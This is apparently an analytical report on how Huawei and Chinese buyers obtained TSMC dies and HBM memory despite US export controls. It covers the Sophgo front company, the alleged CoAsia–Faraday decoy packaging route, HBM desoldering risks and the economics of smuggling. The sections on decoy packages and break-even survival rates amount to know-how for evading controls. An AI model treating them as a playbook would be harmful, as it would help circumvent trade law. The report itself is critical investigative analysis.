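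Sophgo fits the broader idea of a front company, one that orders goods for a hidden buyer who could not lawfully order them. American politicians and analysts often call it a shell company, which is misleading if it suggests that Sophgo had no business of its own. The House letter itself describes Sophgo as a design firm. Being a chip designer also made Sophgo harder to detect as a front, because foundries expect orders from chip designers.

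Heim argued that TSMC could see from the design that the die was for AI work, and that it should not have made such a die for any company headquartered in China. Producing certain advanced chips for a Chinese customer already required a licence. His criticism applies regardless of what Sophgo told TSMC, and even if TSMC could not have discovered Huawei's role. TSMC has not conceded the point and says it is committed to complying with the law.

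### How the order came to light

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910B accelerator to identify its components and found a processor made by TSMC. The finding became public when people described TechInsights' unpublished report to Bloomberg, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). The Taipei Times (2024) reported that TechInsights had informed TSMC before publishing and that TSMC notified the US Commerce Department.

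According to later estimates, TSMC had already made millions of 910B dies by the time it discovered that Huawei was trying to order them through a proxy. Early coverage presented the discovery as a success for TSMC, with Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* describing an attempted order that TSMC had uncovered and refused. TSMC said at the time that it was not aware of being under investigation. In its next annual report, quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Confirms It Notified US About Shipping Chip To Banned Company*, TSMC confirmed that it had alerted the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024.

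Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei that month, but TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo anyway. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nm or below that could be used for AI to China, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List.

Sophgo's denial is hard to reconcile with the account of Reuters's sources, who said the chip that TSMC made for Sophgo was the same as the one inside the 910B. Even if a third party had bought Sophgo's dies and passed them to Huawei without its knowledge, that would not explain why Sophgo's supposed product fitted Huawei's accelerator. The sources were anonymous and no court has tested the evidence, but TSMC's decision to halt production and the US decision to list Sophgo also cast doubt on the denial.

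### Was TSMC fined $1 billion?

Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but that the government had taken no public action against it. Eight days later, in April 2025, Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", which the available evidence does not support.

The $1 billion figure is the legal maximum under US export rules, which allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, here $500 million. SemiAnalysis calls this twice what TSMC "profited", but the $500 million is its estimate of what the wafers cost, not of TSMC's profit. Before imposing a fine, the Commerce Department normally sends a proposed charging letter that lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. Reuters did not report that TSMC had received one.

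Companies do not always pay the maximum penalty, which is twice the value of the transactions. In 2023 Seagate settled with BIS for $300 million, about a quarter of the value of the more than $1.1 billion worth of hard disk drives it had sold to Huawei. In February 2026 Applied Materials did pay the maximum, $252 million for about $126 million of chipmaking equipment sent to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) describes that as the second-highest penalty in BIS's history. Seagate's was higher, so TSMC could not have paid $1 billion by then.

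In a December 2025 letter, House committee chairman John Moolenaar praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable", but cited only the Reuters report of a possible fine as support (House Select Committee on China, 2025). In the August 2026 letter, he referred to "a potential $1 billion penalty". Nearly two years after the teardown, Sophgo had lost its access to American technology and TSMC had lost a customer, but there was still no public sign of a fine.

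### Other orders of the same kind

Sophgo is the only case in which outsiders have matched a die in a Huawei accelerator to another company's order. The evidence for other cases is weaker. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis reported a rumour, which it said it could not verify, that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through a different firm. By September Patel and colleagues were more confident. They believed that Huawei was using shell companies to have TSMC make networking switches for its AI systems, and that it had also had a data-centre processor made on TSMC's more advanced 5 nm process. They claim "ample evidence" that the practice continues, but they mostly present their own judgement.

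If they are right, these orders would have been harder to stop than Sophgo's. An engineer can tell what a large AI die is for from its layout, but a network switch or an ordinary server processor has many legitimate buyers and may fall below every threshold in the chip rules. In that case, only the identity of the final customer makes the sale illegal.

Official statements offer some further support but few details. The House letter of August 2026 says that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, but doesn't name them. An April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China found that shell companies were used to evade foundry checks. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that the government's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule might have removed the licence requirement on which the foundry rule of January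 2025 depends. That would reopen the route for front companies in third countries. Her letter cites reporting that this legal gap "may be" letting chips through, but it doesn't document a second case.

The route has since become harder to use. New US rules took effect on 19 November 2026, and TSMC is halting some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

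### What TechInsights found in the 910C

TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had also obtained Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, and finished its first analyses. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) brought the findings to wide attention on 3 October. TechInsights had examined several samples and concluded that TSMC had made the processor dies. The memory was HBM2E, from Samsung in one sample and from SK hynix in another, according to the full Bloomberg text, which a forum user reposted as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*.

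TSMC replied that the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer product. It had since stopped making and shipping them. TSMC's explanation is plausible, because the 910C uses two 910B dies and Huawei still had a stock of them. SK hynix and Samsung gave much the same assurances of compliance that they would give The Information a year later. Huawei, which was closed for a week-long holiday, did not respond.

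Moolenaar's letter of December 2025 cites the teardown as evidence that Huawei's flagship "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea". That is a fair description of the chips that investigators have opened. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had all acquired 910Bs or 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. But a few samples cannot show what proportion of hundreds of thousands of chips contain TSMC dies, and SemiAnalysis's production figures for 2025 include dies from SMIC.

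The teardown also gives much better evidence about the processor dies than about the memory. A processor die is made to one customer's design. Once TechInsights had identified TSMC as the manufacturer, TSMC could search its orders for the same design, and the search led to Sophgo. HBM2E is a standard product that Samsung and SK hynix sold to many buyers. An analyst can identify a stack's maker and generation, but not who bought it, when it entered China or how many companies handled it on the way.

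Bloomberg wrote that it was unclear when and how Huawei had obtained the memory. A Samsung stack in a 910C could have come from a Chinese customer that bought it openly in 2023 and resold it, or from the rush of purchases in December 2024. It could also have left Taiwan in 2025 attached to a cheap logic die, since the memory in the CoAsia–Faraday allegation was also Samsung HBM2E.

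## What was the alleged CoAsia–Faraday route, and how good is the evidence?

SemiAnalysis has named three companies that could have sent Samsung memory to China attached to a cheap logic die: the distributor CoAsia Electronics, the design firm Faraday Technology and the packaging house SPIL. Faraday's accounts fit part of the allegation. In early 2025 the company sold far more packaged chips than usual, at a margin so low that it was probably reselling expensive components. The accounts do not show whether the logic die was a decoy, whether the packages went to China or whether anyone there removed the memory, so those parts of the allegation depend on SemiAnalysis's word.

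### The alleged chain

CoAsia buys components from manufacturers and resells them. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that it was Samsung's only distributor of HBM in Greater China, which normally includes Taiwan. They alleged that CoAsia was shipping HBM2E to Faraday. Such a sale in Taiwan normally needs no US licence.

Faraday designs ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), chips made for one customer's purpose. It owns no chip plant, but it can take over a customer's design, order the dies from a foundry, buy other parts, arrange the packaging and deliver finished chips. In the alleged scheme, Faraday brought together the memory and the logic die, hired SPIL to join them and shipped the result to China. Apart from the choice of die, this is routine work for a company like Faraday, so neither its supplier nor its packaging house would have found the orders strange.

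SPIL's part was to mount the memory and a "cheap 16nm logic die" in one package. A packaging house follows its customer's instructions and doesn't need to know what the chip is for, so SPIL could have done this without knowing of any plan to take the package apart.

That would be harder to believe if the package was designed to be taken apart. Patel and colleagues suspected that it was, with weak solder that melts at a low temperature, so they put "package" in quotation marks. But they introduced the idea with "we think" and did not describe examining a sample. Finding such solder in a sample would be strong evidence of intent, because a manufacturer normally wants the memory to stay attached.

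The account is vaguest about what happened in China. It says that Chinese companies "can then recover the HBM by desoldering", which describes a possibility, not an observed event. It doesn't name a buyer or workshop, or say how many packages were involved. The passage appears under a heading about Huawei's access to HBM but doesn't identify Huawei as the customer.

### The chart and the private warning

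The evidence Patel and colleagues published in April was a chart of CoAsia's revenue. They wrote that the revenue had "exploded since 2025", right after the export controls came into force, and that this was no coincidence.

The timing is suggestive, but a chart of a distributor's total revenue can't show that HBM caused the increase or that Faraday was the customer, because the total covers everything the distributor sells. A distributor of Samsung HBM in Greater China should lose business when the United States closes the Chinese market to HBM. If its revenue rises instead, it has probably found another large buyer, and a Taiwanese firm that packages the memory for export would be an obvious candidate.

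The chart is also hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's account of the stockpile. If CoAsia handled all of Samsung's HBM sales in the region, its revenue should have risen sharply in December 2024, when Samsung reportedly rushed 7 million stacks to China. Those deliveries probably did not go through CoAsia, since Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Samsung had supplied most of the stockpile "directly". If so, CoAsia was Samsung's only outside distributor but not the only seller of its HBM, and the rise in CoAsia's revenue from January reflects a smaller, separate trade.

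SemiAnalysis probably did not discover the route from the chart. It says it exposed the scheme privately in late January 2025, but does not say to whom. Listed companies in Taiwan publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month, so the latest figures available in late January were for December, before the reported surge. SemiAnalysis must have had another source, perhaps a contact in the supply chain, and used the revenue later as corroboration. This makes the allegation stronger than a guess from a chart, but outsiders cannot assess a source that SemiAnalysis has not described.

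In the same April article, SemiAnalysis claimed that Huawei's accelerators contained TSMC dies, which has held up well, and that TSMC was being fined $1 billion, which has not. Patel and colleagues also take a position on the policy, arguing that "by no means should HBM be allowed to be shipped into China", and they take credit for ending this particular flow. These are reasons to want evidence from other sources, though they don't make the allegation false.

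### What Faraday's accounts show

Faraday's results offer a better test than CoAsia's total revenue because Faraday divides its sales into three kinds: licence fees for ready-made circuit designs, one-off fees for engineering work, and mass-production revenue from finished chips. Packages containing HBM would fall under mass production.

The 2025 figures below, in millions of New Taiwan dollars, come from Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q1 2025 earnings summary* (2025), Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q2 2025 earnings summary* (2025) and Faraday Technology's *Faraday Reports Third Quarter 2025 Results* (2025). The amounts for late 2024 are calculated from the growth rates in the first of these.

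| Quarter | Total revenue | Mass production | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | about 2,950 | about 2,180 | about 1,265 | 42.8% |
| January–March 2025 | 7,438 | 6,581 | 1,508 | 20.3% |
| April–June 2025 | 4,512 | 3,811 | 1,091 | 24.2% |
| July–September 2025 | 3,236 | 2,331 | 1,075 | 33.2% |

Faraday's mass-production revenue tripled in the first quarter in which the HBM controls fully applied. Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q4 2024 earnings summary* puts mass-production revenue for all of 2024 at NT$7,255 million, so the quarter's total was about 90% of the previous year's. Faraday attributed 78.1% of the quarter's mass-production revenue, or about NT$5.1 billion, to AI and high-performance computing.

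The margin is more informative than the size of the increase. Compared with the previous quarter, revenue rose by about NT$4,490 million but gross profit by only about NT$243 million:

243 ÷ 4,490 ≈ 5%

For every extra NT$100 in sales, Faraday spent about NT$95 on producing or buying what it sold. The quarter before, it had kept more than NT$40 of every NT$100 in sales after these costs. A design firm's margin falls like this when it buys a costly component for a customer and passes it on with a small markup. HBM fits that description well, though other parts of an advanced package are expensive too.

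Faraday quite likely bought a large amount of HBM in early 2025 and sold it inside finished packages. CoAsia's revenue reportedly rose at the same time, which supports the link between the two companies, although Faraday's results do not name its suppliers.

The same figures give a rough ceiling on how much memory could have taken this route. In the first half of 2025, Faraday's mass-production revenue exceeded its late-2024 level by about NT$6.0 billion over the two quarters. At the exchange rate in its third-quarter release, NT$29.84 to the dollar, that is about $200 million. Suppose that all of it paid for HBM2E at between $140 and $240 a stack, the two prices implied by earlier estimates:

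$200 million ÷ $240 ≈ 0.8 million stacks

$200 million ÷ $140 ≈ 1.4 million stacks

Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for between 100,000 and 180,000 accelerators if no stacks were lost. The real number was almost certainly lower, because the revenue also had to cover logic dies, packaging and Faraday's markup, and the memory may well have become more expensive once China could no longer import it openly. Even the highest estimate is about a tenth of the 13 million stacks that China is thought to have obtained. If the allegation is true, the route was valuable to whoever used it but was never China's main source of memory stacks.

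### Could this have been ordinary business?

Faraday was already packaging HBM before the United States restricted it. *Faraday and Kiwimoore Succeed in 2.5D Packaging Project for Mass Production* (2024), an October press release from Faraday Technology, announced a joint product with Kiwimoore, which makes networking technology for AI systems. The product used 2.5D packaging, in which dies sit side by side on an interposer, and combined Kiwimoore's chiplets (small dies that are assembled into a larger chip) with parts from other suppliers. Kiwimoore's chief executive, Mochen Tien, praised Faraday for ensuring a "stable supply of critical components such as interposers and HBM memory".

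Faraday therefore had a supply of HBM, a way to package it and at least one product in volume production two months before BIS published the HBM rule. Kiwimoore's parts had real functions, such as moving data between dies and handling network traffic. This is good evidence that Faraday did not enter the business to build decoys.

The company had also told investors to expect growth. Semiconductor Packaging News' *Faraday expects contributions from AI to keep rising* summarises a 2024 Taipei Times report that Faraday had raised its forecast for AI-related revenue to a "high single digit", presumably a percentage of total revenue. Its president, Steve Wang, expected more in 2025 as further AI chips entered mass production. On 23 April 2025, a week after SemiAnalysis published its allegation, the analyst Vincent Fernando similarly attributed the surge to demand for CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting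 processors and HBM together on an interposer. In his note, listed on Smartkarma's *Faraday Technology (3035 TT)*, he also expected very strong momentum in the second quarter.

These forecasts explain why Faraday's AI sales grew but not why they grew so much. The company's 2024 revenue was about NT$11.1 billion, so a high single-digit share would have been at most about NT$1 billion. AI and high-performance computing brought in five times that in the first quarter of 2025 alone. Mass-production revenue then fell by 42% in the second quarter and 39% in the third. A successful AI chip would normally sell for longer, though one large order could produce the same pattern.

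An innocent explanation fits the timing much better. A Chinese company may have had a genuine AI chip that was slow enough to stay below the US limits on processors. Once the HBM rule applied, the company could no longer import the memory for packaging in China, but it could still import the finished chip. It would have had good reason to move the packaging to Taiwan, and a firm like Faraday could have arranged everything. Faraday's revenue would then have jumped in January 2025, but its margin would have collapsed because most of the money would have gone on memory.

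No public source reports that this happened, but it would have produced the same table as a decoy scheme, so Faraday's accounts are not enough to distinguish the two. That would require knowing how fast the logic die was, whether anyone had written software for it, and whether a customer in China ever ran it. SemiAnalysis has published none of these details.

Faraday's small profit is also weak evidence against a knowing evasion scheme. Its extra gross profit in its record quarter was about $8 million, a small reward for knowingly risking its access to American technology. Either Faraday thought the business was lawful, or it badly misjudged the risk. Someone else in the chain may have earned more.

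### A cheap die or a non-functional one?

SemiAnalysis has described the die in two ways. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues called it cheap and wrote that shipping the package to China was "technically allowed". In September, Patel and colleagues wrote that CoAsia and Faraday had supplied "non-functional chips with HBM" and cited the scheme as an example of HBM smuggling. They did not explain the change.

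The difference could decide whether the exports were legal, because BIS exempts a package only if its dominant function is processing. The exporter could argue that a package with a slow but working die meets that test, but could not argue this if the die did not work. The April wording describes the use of a gap in the rule, while the September wording, taken literally, is an accusation that the exporter broke it.

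SemiAnalysis may have learned more about the die over the summer, or "non-functional" may have been a loose description of a chip that no customer would want to use. Grunewald and Akula used a milder term in February 2026, "very simple processor chips", which implies that the dies worked.

The dates give some support to the milder version. BIS published the exemption on 2 December 2024, and SemiAnalysis was warning about the route in late January. A foundry generally needs two or three months to turn a finished 16 nm design into wafers, before any packaging. Nobody could have read the rule, designed a die to exploit it and had packages on the way to China within eight weeks. If the shipments had begun by then, the die was either an existing product, which probably worked, or something a customer had ordered before knowing the exemption's terms. The second is possible, because buyers had expected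 some kind of HBM control for months, but it would have been a gamble.

### What the companies replied

According to TechRadar, Faraday denied breaching export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Wang also told the Taipei Times that nobody could recover HBM by desoldering it, a technical claim that needs to be assessed separately.

Faraday's two other statements could both be true even if SemiAnalysis's original account is accurate. SemiAnalysis had written in April that the exports were technically allowed. It had not claimed that Faraday dealt with Huawei, only that packages went to China and that companies there could remove the memory. A Chinese firm with no visible connection to Huawei could have bought the packages and resold the memory, much as Sophgo acted as an intermediary between TSMC and Huawei.

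Faraday's denial would have been stronger if it had identified the product, its customer and its use. Design firms often owe their customers confidentiality, so leaving these out is not evidence of guilt. But the denial doesn't answer the most important question, which is what the logic die was for.

At the time, the denial of ties to Huawei concerned mainly US law. Taiwan did not add Huawei and the foundry SMIC to its own export control list until 14 June 2025, according to TechInsights' *Taiwan’s Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC* (2025). Faraday's record quarter had ended more than two months earlier.

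Neither SemiAnalysis's articles nor TechRadar's account includes a reply from CoAsia or SPIL. Samsung said it stopped doing business with Huawei after the restrictions began, according to a news report reposted on the chip industry forum SemiWiki, but that statement does not address CoAsia. Samsung could sell to CoAsia, its distributor, and CoAsia could sell to Faraday, without either of them dealing with Huawei.

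### Did the flow stop?

By September 2025 Patel and colleagues believed the shipments had ended, because "revenue numbers" had returned to normal. They credited their own warnings, given privately in January and publicly in April.

Faraday's results support the first part of this. Its mass-production revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only about 7% above the level of late 2024, so by that autumn it had largely stopped selling whatever it had sold in such volume early in the year. There was no second surge in early 2026. According to a later entry on Quartr, first-quarter revenue was lower than a year earlier.

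The claim about the cause is weaker. Most of Faraday's record quarter came after the private warning in late January, and in the following quarter mass-production revenue was still about 75% higher than before the surge. Orders already in production could explain some of this delay, and quarterly totals would hide a fall that began in March. The public allegation in April fits the decline more closely, because a packaging house or distributor might well have grown nervous once it was publicly named. But the decline also followed BIS's new checks on chips made at 16 nm and below, which applied from 31 January. It is also possible that a legitimate customer had received everything it ordered.

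In its October 2025 results, Faraday Technology presented new 2.5D and 3D packaging projects from North American customers as a success for its "regional market diversification strategy". The phrase implies that Faraday had depended heavily on customers in one region, but the company did not say which one. It also said that using several foundries would reduce its exposure to geopolitical risk. Many Taiwanese chip companies would have said the same in 2025, so these statements are at most a hint that some of Faraday's earlier business had become difficult.

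The return to normal at CoAsia and Faraday also cannot show that the method had disappeared. A buyer could have switched to another design firm and another source of memory, and neither company's revenue would have shown it. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that HBM smuggling might continue through other sources.

Later accounts add little. Grunewald and Akula took their judgement that the route had closed from SemiAnalysis, and in places they sound more certain than SemiAnalysis did. They state that the chips were designed to let the memory come off easily, but SemiAnalysis only supposed that it had been attached that way. They date the scheme to "late 2024 and early 2025", although an ordinary Chinese buyer had little reason to pay for a decoy before the HBM rule applied.

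### Was there an official investigation?

Public accounts of the case mention no official investigation. In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula were still urging BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly broken the rules, which suggests that they knew of no inquiry. TechRadar mentions none either in its return to the allegation nine months later. This is weak evidence that no investigation exists, because export investigations usually begin in private. The US investigation of TSMC, for example, became known through anonymous sources rather than an announcement.

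If packages left for China after BIS's foundry rule began to apply, there should be a datasheet from the chip's designer or a statement of its transistor count. An investigator could compare either document with one surviving package to determine whether the die was a working product.

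## Can chips and memory be removed from one product and reused in another?

Chinese workshops have moved processors and memory between gaming cards since at least 2023. Recovering HBM from a package is harder, and no outsider has publicly examined a recovered stack. Faraday's president, Steve Wang, responded to the allegation against his company by telling the Taipei Times, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering." Desoldering means heating a solder joint until the part it holds comes off. Patel and colleagues had suspected that somebody built the packages with weak solder to make the HBM easy to remove. The smugglers who spoke to The Information in November 2026 described workshops that recover HBM as a business and ruin many stacks in the process.

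TechRadar compares these accounts and writes that the workshops are "doing precisely" what Wang had ruled out. Recovering one working stack would disprove the word "impossible", but it would not show that anyone could have opened Faraday's packages a year and a half earlier. The workshops reportedly handle a newer generation of memory, HBM3E instead of HBM2E, in packages that a smuggler may have ordered with removal in mind.

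Wang knew the subject, since by April 2024 his company mainly sold advanced packaging design for AI chips, including interposer design, according to the Taipei Times. He also had an obvious stake in the answer. His claim is most plausible for a normally built package, whereas SemiAnalysis was describing an abnormal one, so both could be right.

### What holds a stack in place

An HBM stack reaches the packaging house as a bare component with several thousand solder bumps on its underside. It needs that many because every generation up to HBM3E has 1,024 data connections, plus others for power, commands and testing. The bumps are roughly 55 micrometres apart. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wiring that fine, so the stack sits on an interposer.

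The packaging house then usually fills the narrow gap under the stack with a liquid resin, which hardens and spreads mechanical strain across the whole underside instead of leaving it all on the bumps. The resin is probably a bigger obstacle to recovering the stack than the solder, because heat melts solder but only softens hardened resin, which keeps much of its grip. Many packages also have a moulding compound around the sides of the stacks and the processor.

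Makers of accelerators treat these joints as permanent. They test stacks before assembly because replacing a bad one afterwards is rarely practical, and a single failed stack can make a whole package of expensive parts unusable. This is good evidence for Wang's view of normal packages but weaker evidence about smugglers, who do not need to save the processor or guarantee that the result will work for years.

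Even with weak solder, a package would not be easy to open if the packaging house applied resin as usual. Patel and colleagues did not mention the resin, but they wrote that they meant "packaged" in the loosest possible sense, which suggests they imagined something less solid than a normal accelerator.

Attaching the memory loosely would also weaken the exporter's legal position. BIS's exemption applies only if the package's dominant function is processing, and the exporter would struggle to argue that if the memory were barely attached. A processor can use HBM only through thousands of reliable connections, and those normally make the memory hard to remove.

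### Why heat can ruin it

Silicon expands very little when heated, while resin and the package substrate expand several times as much, so a package made of all three bends as it warms. The memory dies tolerate bending poorly because the manufacturer grinds them thinner than a human hair to fit eight or more into a stack less than a millimetre high. A crack too small to see can cut some of the vertical connections that run through the dies.

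This explains both dangers described in the Korean accounts of The Information's report. Rapid heating makes one part of the stack much hotter than another, so neighbouring layers pull against each other. Long heating gives the materials more time to deform and the joints more time to deteriorate.

Heating a stack to remove it can also damage the joints inside it. In current HBM, small solder bumps usually connect the dies within the stack, similar to the outer joints that a workshop wants to break, and heat applied from outside reaches them too. The manufacturer's resin between the dies helps hold them in position, but each round of heating turns more of the solder into brittle compounds, and a joint that survives may fail later. SemiAnalysis's suspicion about the solder matters because a workshop could expect to lose far fewer stacks if the outer joints gave way well before the inner ones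 were in danger.

Moisture can also damage the parts. Resin slowly absorbs it from the air, and if the part then heats up quickly, the moisture turns to steam and can split the layers apart. Chipmakers therefore ship sensitive parts in sealed bags with a drying agent. Parts smuggled across a border in luggage or a car boot may not be packed this way, although none of the public accounts describe how the smugglers store them.

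Some of the damage is hard to notice. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks and needs regular refreshing. Excessive heat can make some cells leak faster, so a stack might pass a brief test but then produce errors under sustained load in an AI data centre.

How often this happens is unknown. Stan writes that many stacks crack or warp, and TechRadar, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, says failure rates are high. Neither gives a percentage, and both claims probably come from The Information's sources.

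### From a loose stack to a working accelerator

Reusing a removed HBM stack also requires mounting it on a new interposer. The stack's underside has to be clean and even enough for thousands of new connections. HBM has some spare connections to replace faulty ones, but not enough to make up for widespread damage.

HBM is easier to reuse because manufacturers follow a common specification for each generation, including the arrangement of the connections. This lets a chip designer buy from more than one manufacturer. Huawei, for example, has used both Samsung and SK hynix memory in the Ascend 910C. Stacks from different generations are not interchangeable in this way. The 910C uses HBM2E, so the HBM3E in the November 2026 reports would need an accelerator designed for it.

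The buyer has less tolerance for failure than the smuggler. A smuggler who loses one stack can still sell the next, but an accelerator may need eight good ones at once. If each recovered stack has a 95% chance of surviving the second assembly, and the failures are independent, the chance that all eight survive is:

0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

If each stack has a 99% chance of working, the chance that all eight in a package work is 92%. At 90% per stack, it falls to 43%. These figures leave out failures of the processor dies and the interposer. At $4,000 a stack, every failed package wastes $32,000 of memory, because a workshop is unlikely to recover the same stacks a second time. A careful buyer would therefore pay full price only for tested stacks, or demand a discount on untested ones.

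Several smugglers reportedly compete on this route, which is some indirect evidence that the memory works, since buyers would presumably stop paying if most of it failed. But supply is so short that buyers may accept a high failure rate for a while, and they have little recourse against a smuggler who cheats them. A laboratory could settle much of the question by examining the memory in a recent Chinese accelerator for old resin or signs of a second soldering. No published teardown has identified a stack recovered in this way.

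### How many stacks have to survive?

The trade breaks even when the money from the surviving stacks covers the cost of all the stacks sent:

Break-even survival rate = cost per stack sent ÷ selling price per surviving stack

The reported selling price is about $4,000. The costs, including that of the memory itself, are mostly guesswork. A National Taiwan University summary of a March 2025 newspaper article puts the HBM in an Nvidia H100 at up to $1,500, apparently for the whole chip. The H100 has five working stacks, so each would be up to about $300. Memory prices have since risen sharply, so this is a weak guide to what a smuggler pays in late 2026. The same summary quotes Shih-Chieh Chang, a research director at Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, who said that AI chip developers "often find it nearly impossible to purchase HBM". A small design firm with no real product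 might have to pay well above the usual price.

The table below uses three sets of assumed costs. They are illustrations, not estimates of any actual smuggler's accounts. Broken stacks count as worthless.

| Per stack sent | Low cost | Middle cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $300 | $600 | $1,500 |
| Share of decoy processor and packaging | $150 | $300 | $500 |
| Transport, removal and testing | $50 | $100 | $200 |
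| Total | $500 | $1,000 | $2,200 |
| Break-even survival rate at $4,000 | 12.5% | 25% | 55% |
| Break-even survival rate at $2,400 | 21% | 42% | 92% |

The last row allows for middlemen. The $4,000 figure came from a broker, and the person who paid for the memory and packaging may receive much less. If brokers and couriers keep 40%, the smuggler is left with $2,400 for each good stack.

In the middle case, a smuggler can lose three stacks in four and still break even if the rest sell at full price. If half survive, each stack sent brings in $2,000 on average against a cost of $1,000. Losing one package in ten to seizure at the border raises the break-even survival rate only from 25% to about 28%. TechRadar's remark that the margins are large enough for nobody to mind the risk is therefore reasonable for the low and middle cases, but it would be wrong for a smuggler who pays $1,500 for each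 stack and sells through several intermediaries.

The result depends far more on the Chinese price than on the workshop's skill. The same broker said HBM3E sold for only several hundred dollars a year earlier. If that means $600, even the low-cost smuggler would have needed 83% of the stacks to survive, and the middle-cost smuggler would have lost money with no breakages. This fits The Information's description of a technique that had only begun to catch on. But the earlier price is puzzling, because it was not far above what a lawful buyer might have paid, even though the HBM rule had been in force for almost a year. Perhaps old stock or other illicit supplies were still plentiful, or the broker exaggerated the rise.

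A similar calculation helps in assessing Faraday's alleged role. The stockpile estimates imply that HBM2E cost between $140 and $240 a stack. Under the low-cost assumptions, packaging, transport and removal bring the total to between $340 and $440. If half the stacks broke, a buyer would have had to pay between $680 and $880 for each working stack to cover the costs. HBM2E was also older than the HBM3E that reportedly sold for several hundred dollars later that year. A buyer with accelerators designed for HBM2E might still have paid, but the scheme would have made much more financial sense if few stacks broke. The costs therefore suggest that either the package was easy to open, as SemiAnalysis described, or the product was legitimate and nobody planned to open it.

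The high price should last as long as the shortage does. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume in late November 2026. Huawei was shipping accelerators with HBM that it presented as its own, but it did not name a manufacturer. If Chinese output grew enough to lower the price to $1,000, the middle-cost smuggler would again need every stack to survive.

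### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

Evidence for the reuse of ordinary graphics cards is much better, because sellers advertise the results openly. The trade became visible in late 2023, around the time that the United States restricted Nvidia's RTX 4090, then its fastest gaming card. Although Nvidia sold it for games, the card performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance above the limit of 4,800 for consumer products:

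330 × 16 = 5,280

That November, hardware sites published photographs of workers in China stripping large numbers of RTX 4090s and rebuilding them for AI work. Many of these cards had probably entered the country lawfully before the restriction took effect, so taking them apart was a commercial decision and not in itself a sign of smuggling.

A gaming card is awkward to put in a server because its cooler is three or four slots thick and its open fans blow warm air around inside the case. Server builders want to pack cards tightly, so they prefer a "blower" card, which is two slots thick and pushes hot air out of the back. The workshops moved the processor and memory chips from the original board to a more compact one and fitted a blower cooler. They could then sell the leftover boards and coolers.

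The workshops later increased the memory too. A card's memory capacity limits the size of the AI model it can hold, and Nvidia gives its gaming cards much less memory than its data-centre products. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, in twelve chips on one side of the board. A new board with chips on both sides holds twenty-four, doubling the total to 48 gigabytes. Buyers outside China have run AI models on these cards, so there is little doubt that they work. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* also lists an RTX 3090 with 48 gigabytes and an RTX 5080 with 32, each twice the standard amount.

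The same article describes a more ambitious product. In September 2026 a Shenzhen company, Suqiao, was offering an RTX 5090 with 96 gigabytes, three times the original amount, for $3,888. The capacity is technically plausible. A standard RTX 5090 has sixteen memory chips of 2 gigabytes each, and a board with chips of 3 gigabytes on both sides would hold:

16 × 2 × 3 = 96 gigabytes

Nvidia sells a professional card with the same amount of memory and a closely related processor, so the processor family can clearly support it.

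The price is harder to explain. Tom's Hardware calculated that it was 35% below the US price of an unmodified RTX 5090, which implies a US price of about $5,980. Suqiao would have been charging that much less for the same processor with three times the memory, during a memory shortage. It may have bought its cards before prices rose, or salvaged processors from broken ones. The low price could also have been a way to attract enquiries about something else. Gerke's *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht* also questioned both the price and the specifications. The listing shows only that Suqiao was willing to advertise the card. Until an independent buyer tests one, the 96-gigabyte version deserves less confidence than the 48-gigabyte RTX 4090.

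### The RTX 5090 video

Several outlets, relying on a leaked video, reported in October 2026 that workshops were now converting the RTX 5090 on an industrial scale. The video shows workers moving processors and memory from retail cards to blower cards for AI servers. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) briefly summarizes a Tom's Hardware story and repeats its estimate that workshops convert thousands of cards a day. Kicevski was more cautious, writing in *RTX 5090 Cards Are Being Rebuilt for AI Server Racks* (2026) only that the footage "appears to show" a workshop doing this.

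The method in the video is believable because workshops had been doing the same with the RTX 4090 for three years. The estimate of 2,000 cards a day is much less certain. Over a year, that rate would come to 730,000 cards, worth about $3.7 billion at the September US price of roughly $5,000 each. Nvidia has also reportedly stopped producing the RTX 5090, so the workshops would have to find all those cards in a shrinking supply. They may have reached that rate for a few days or weeks, but a video of one busy site cannot establish a national average.

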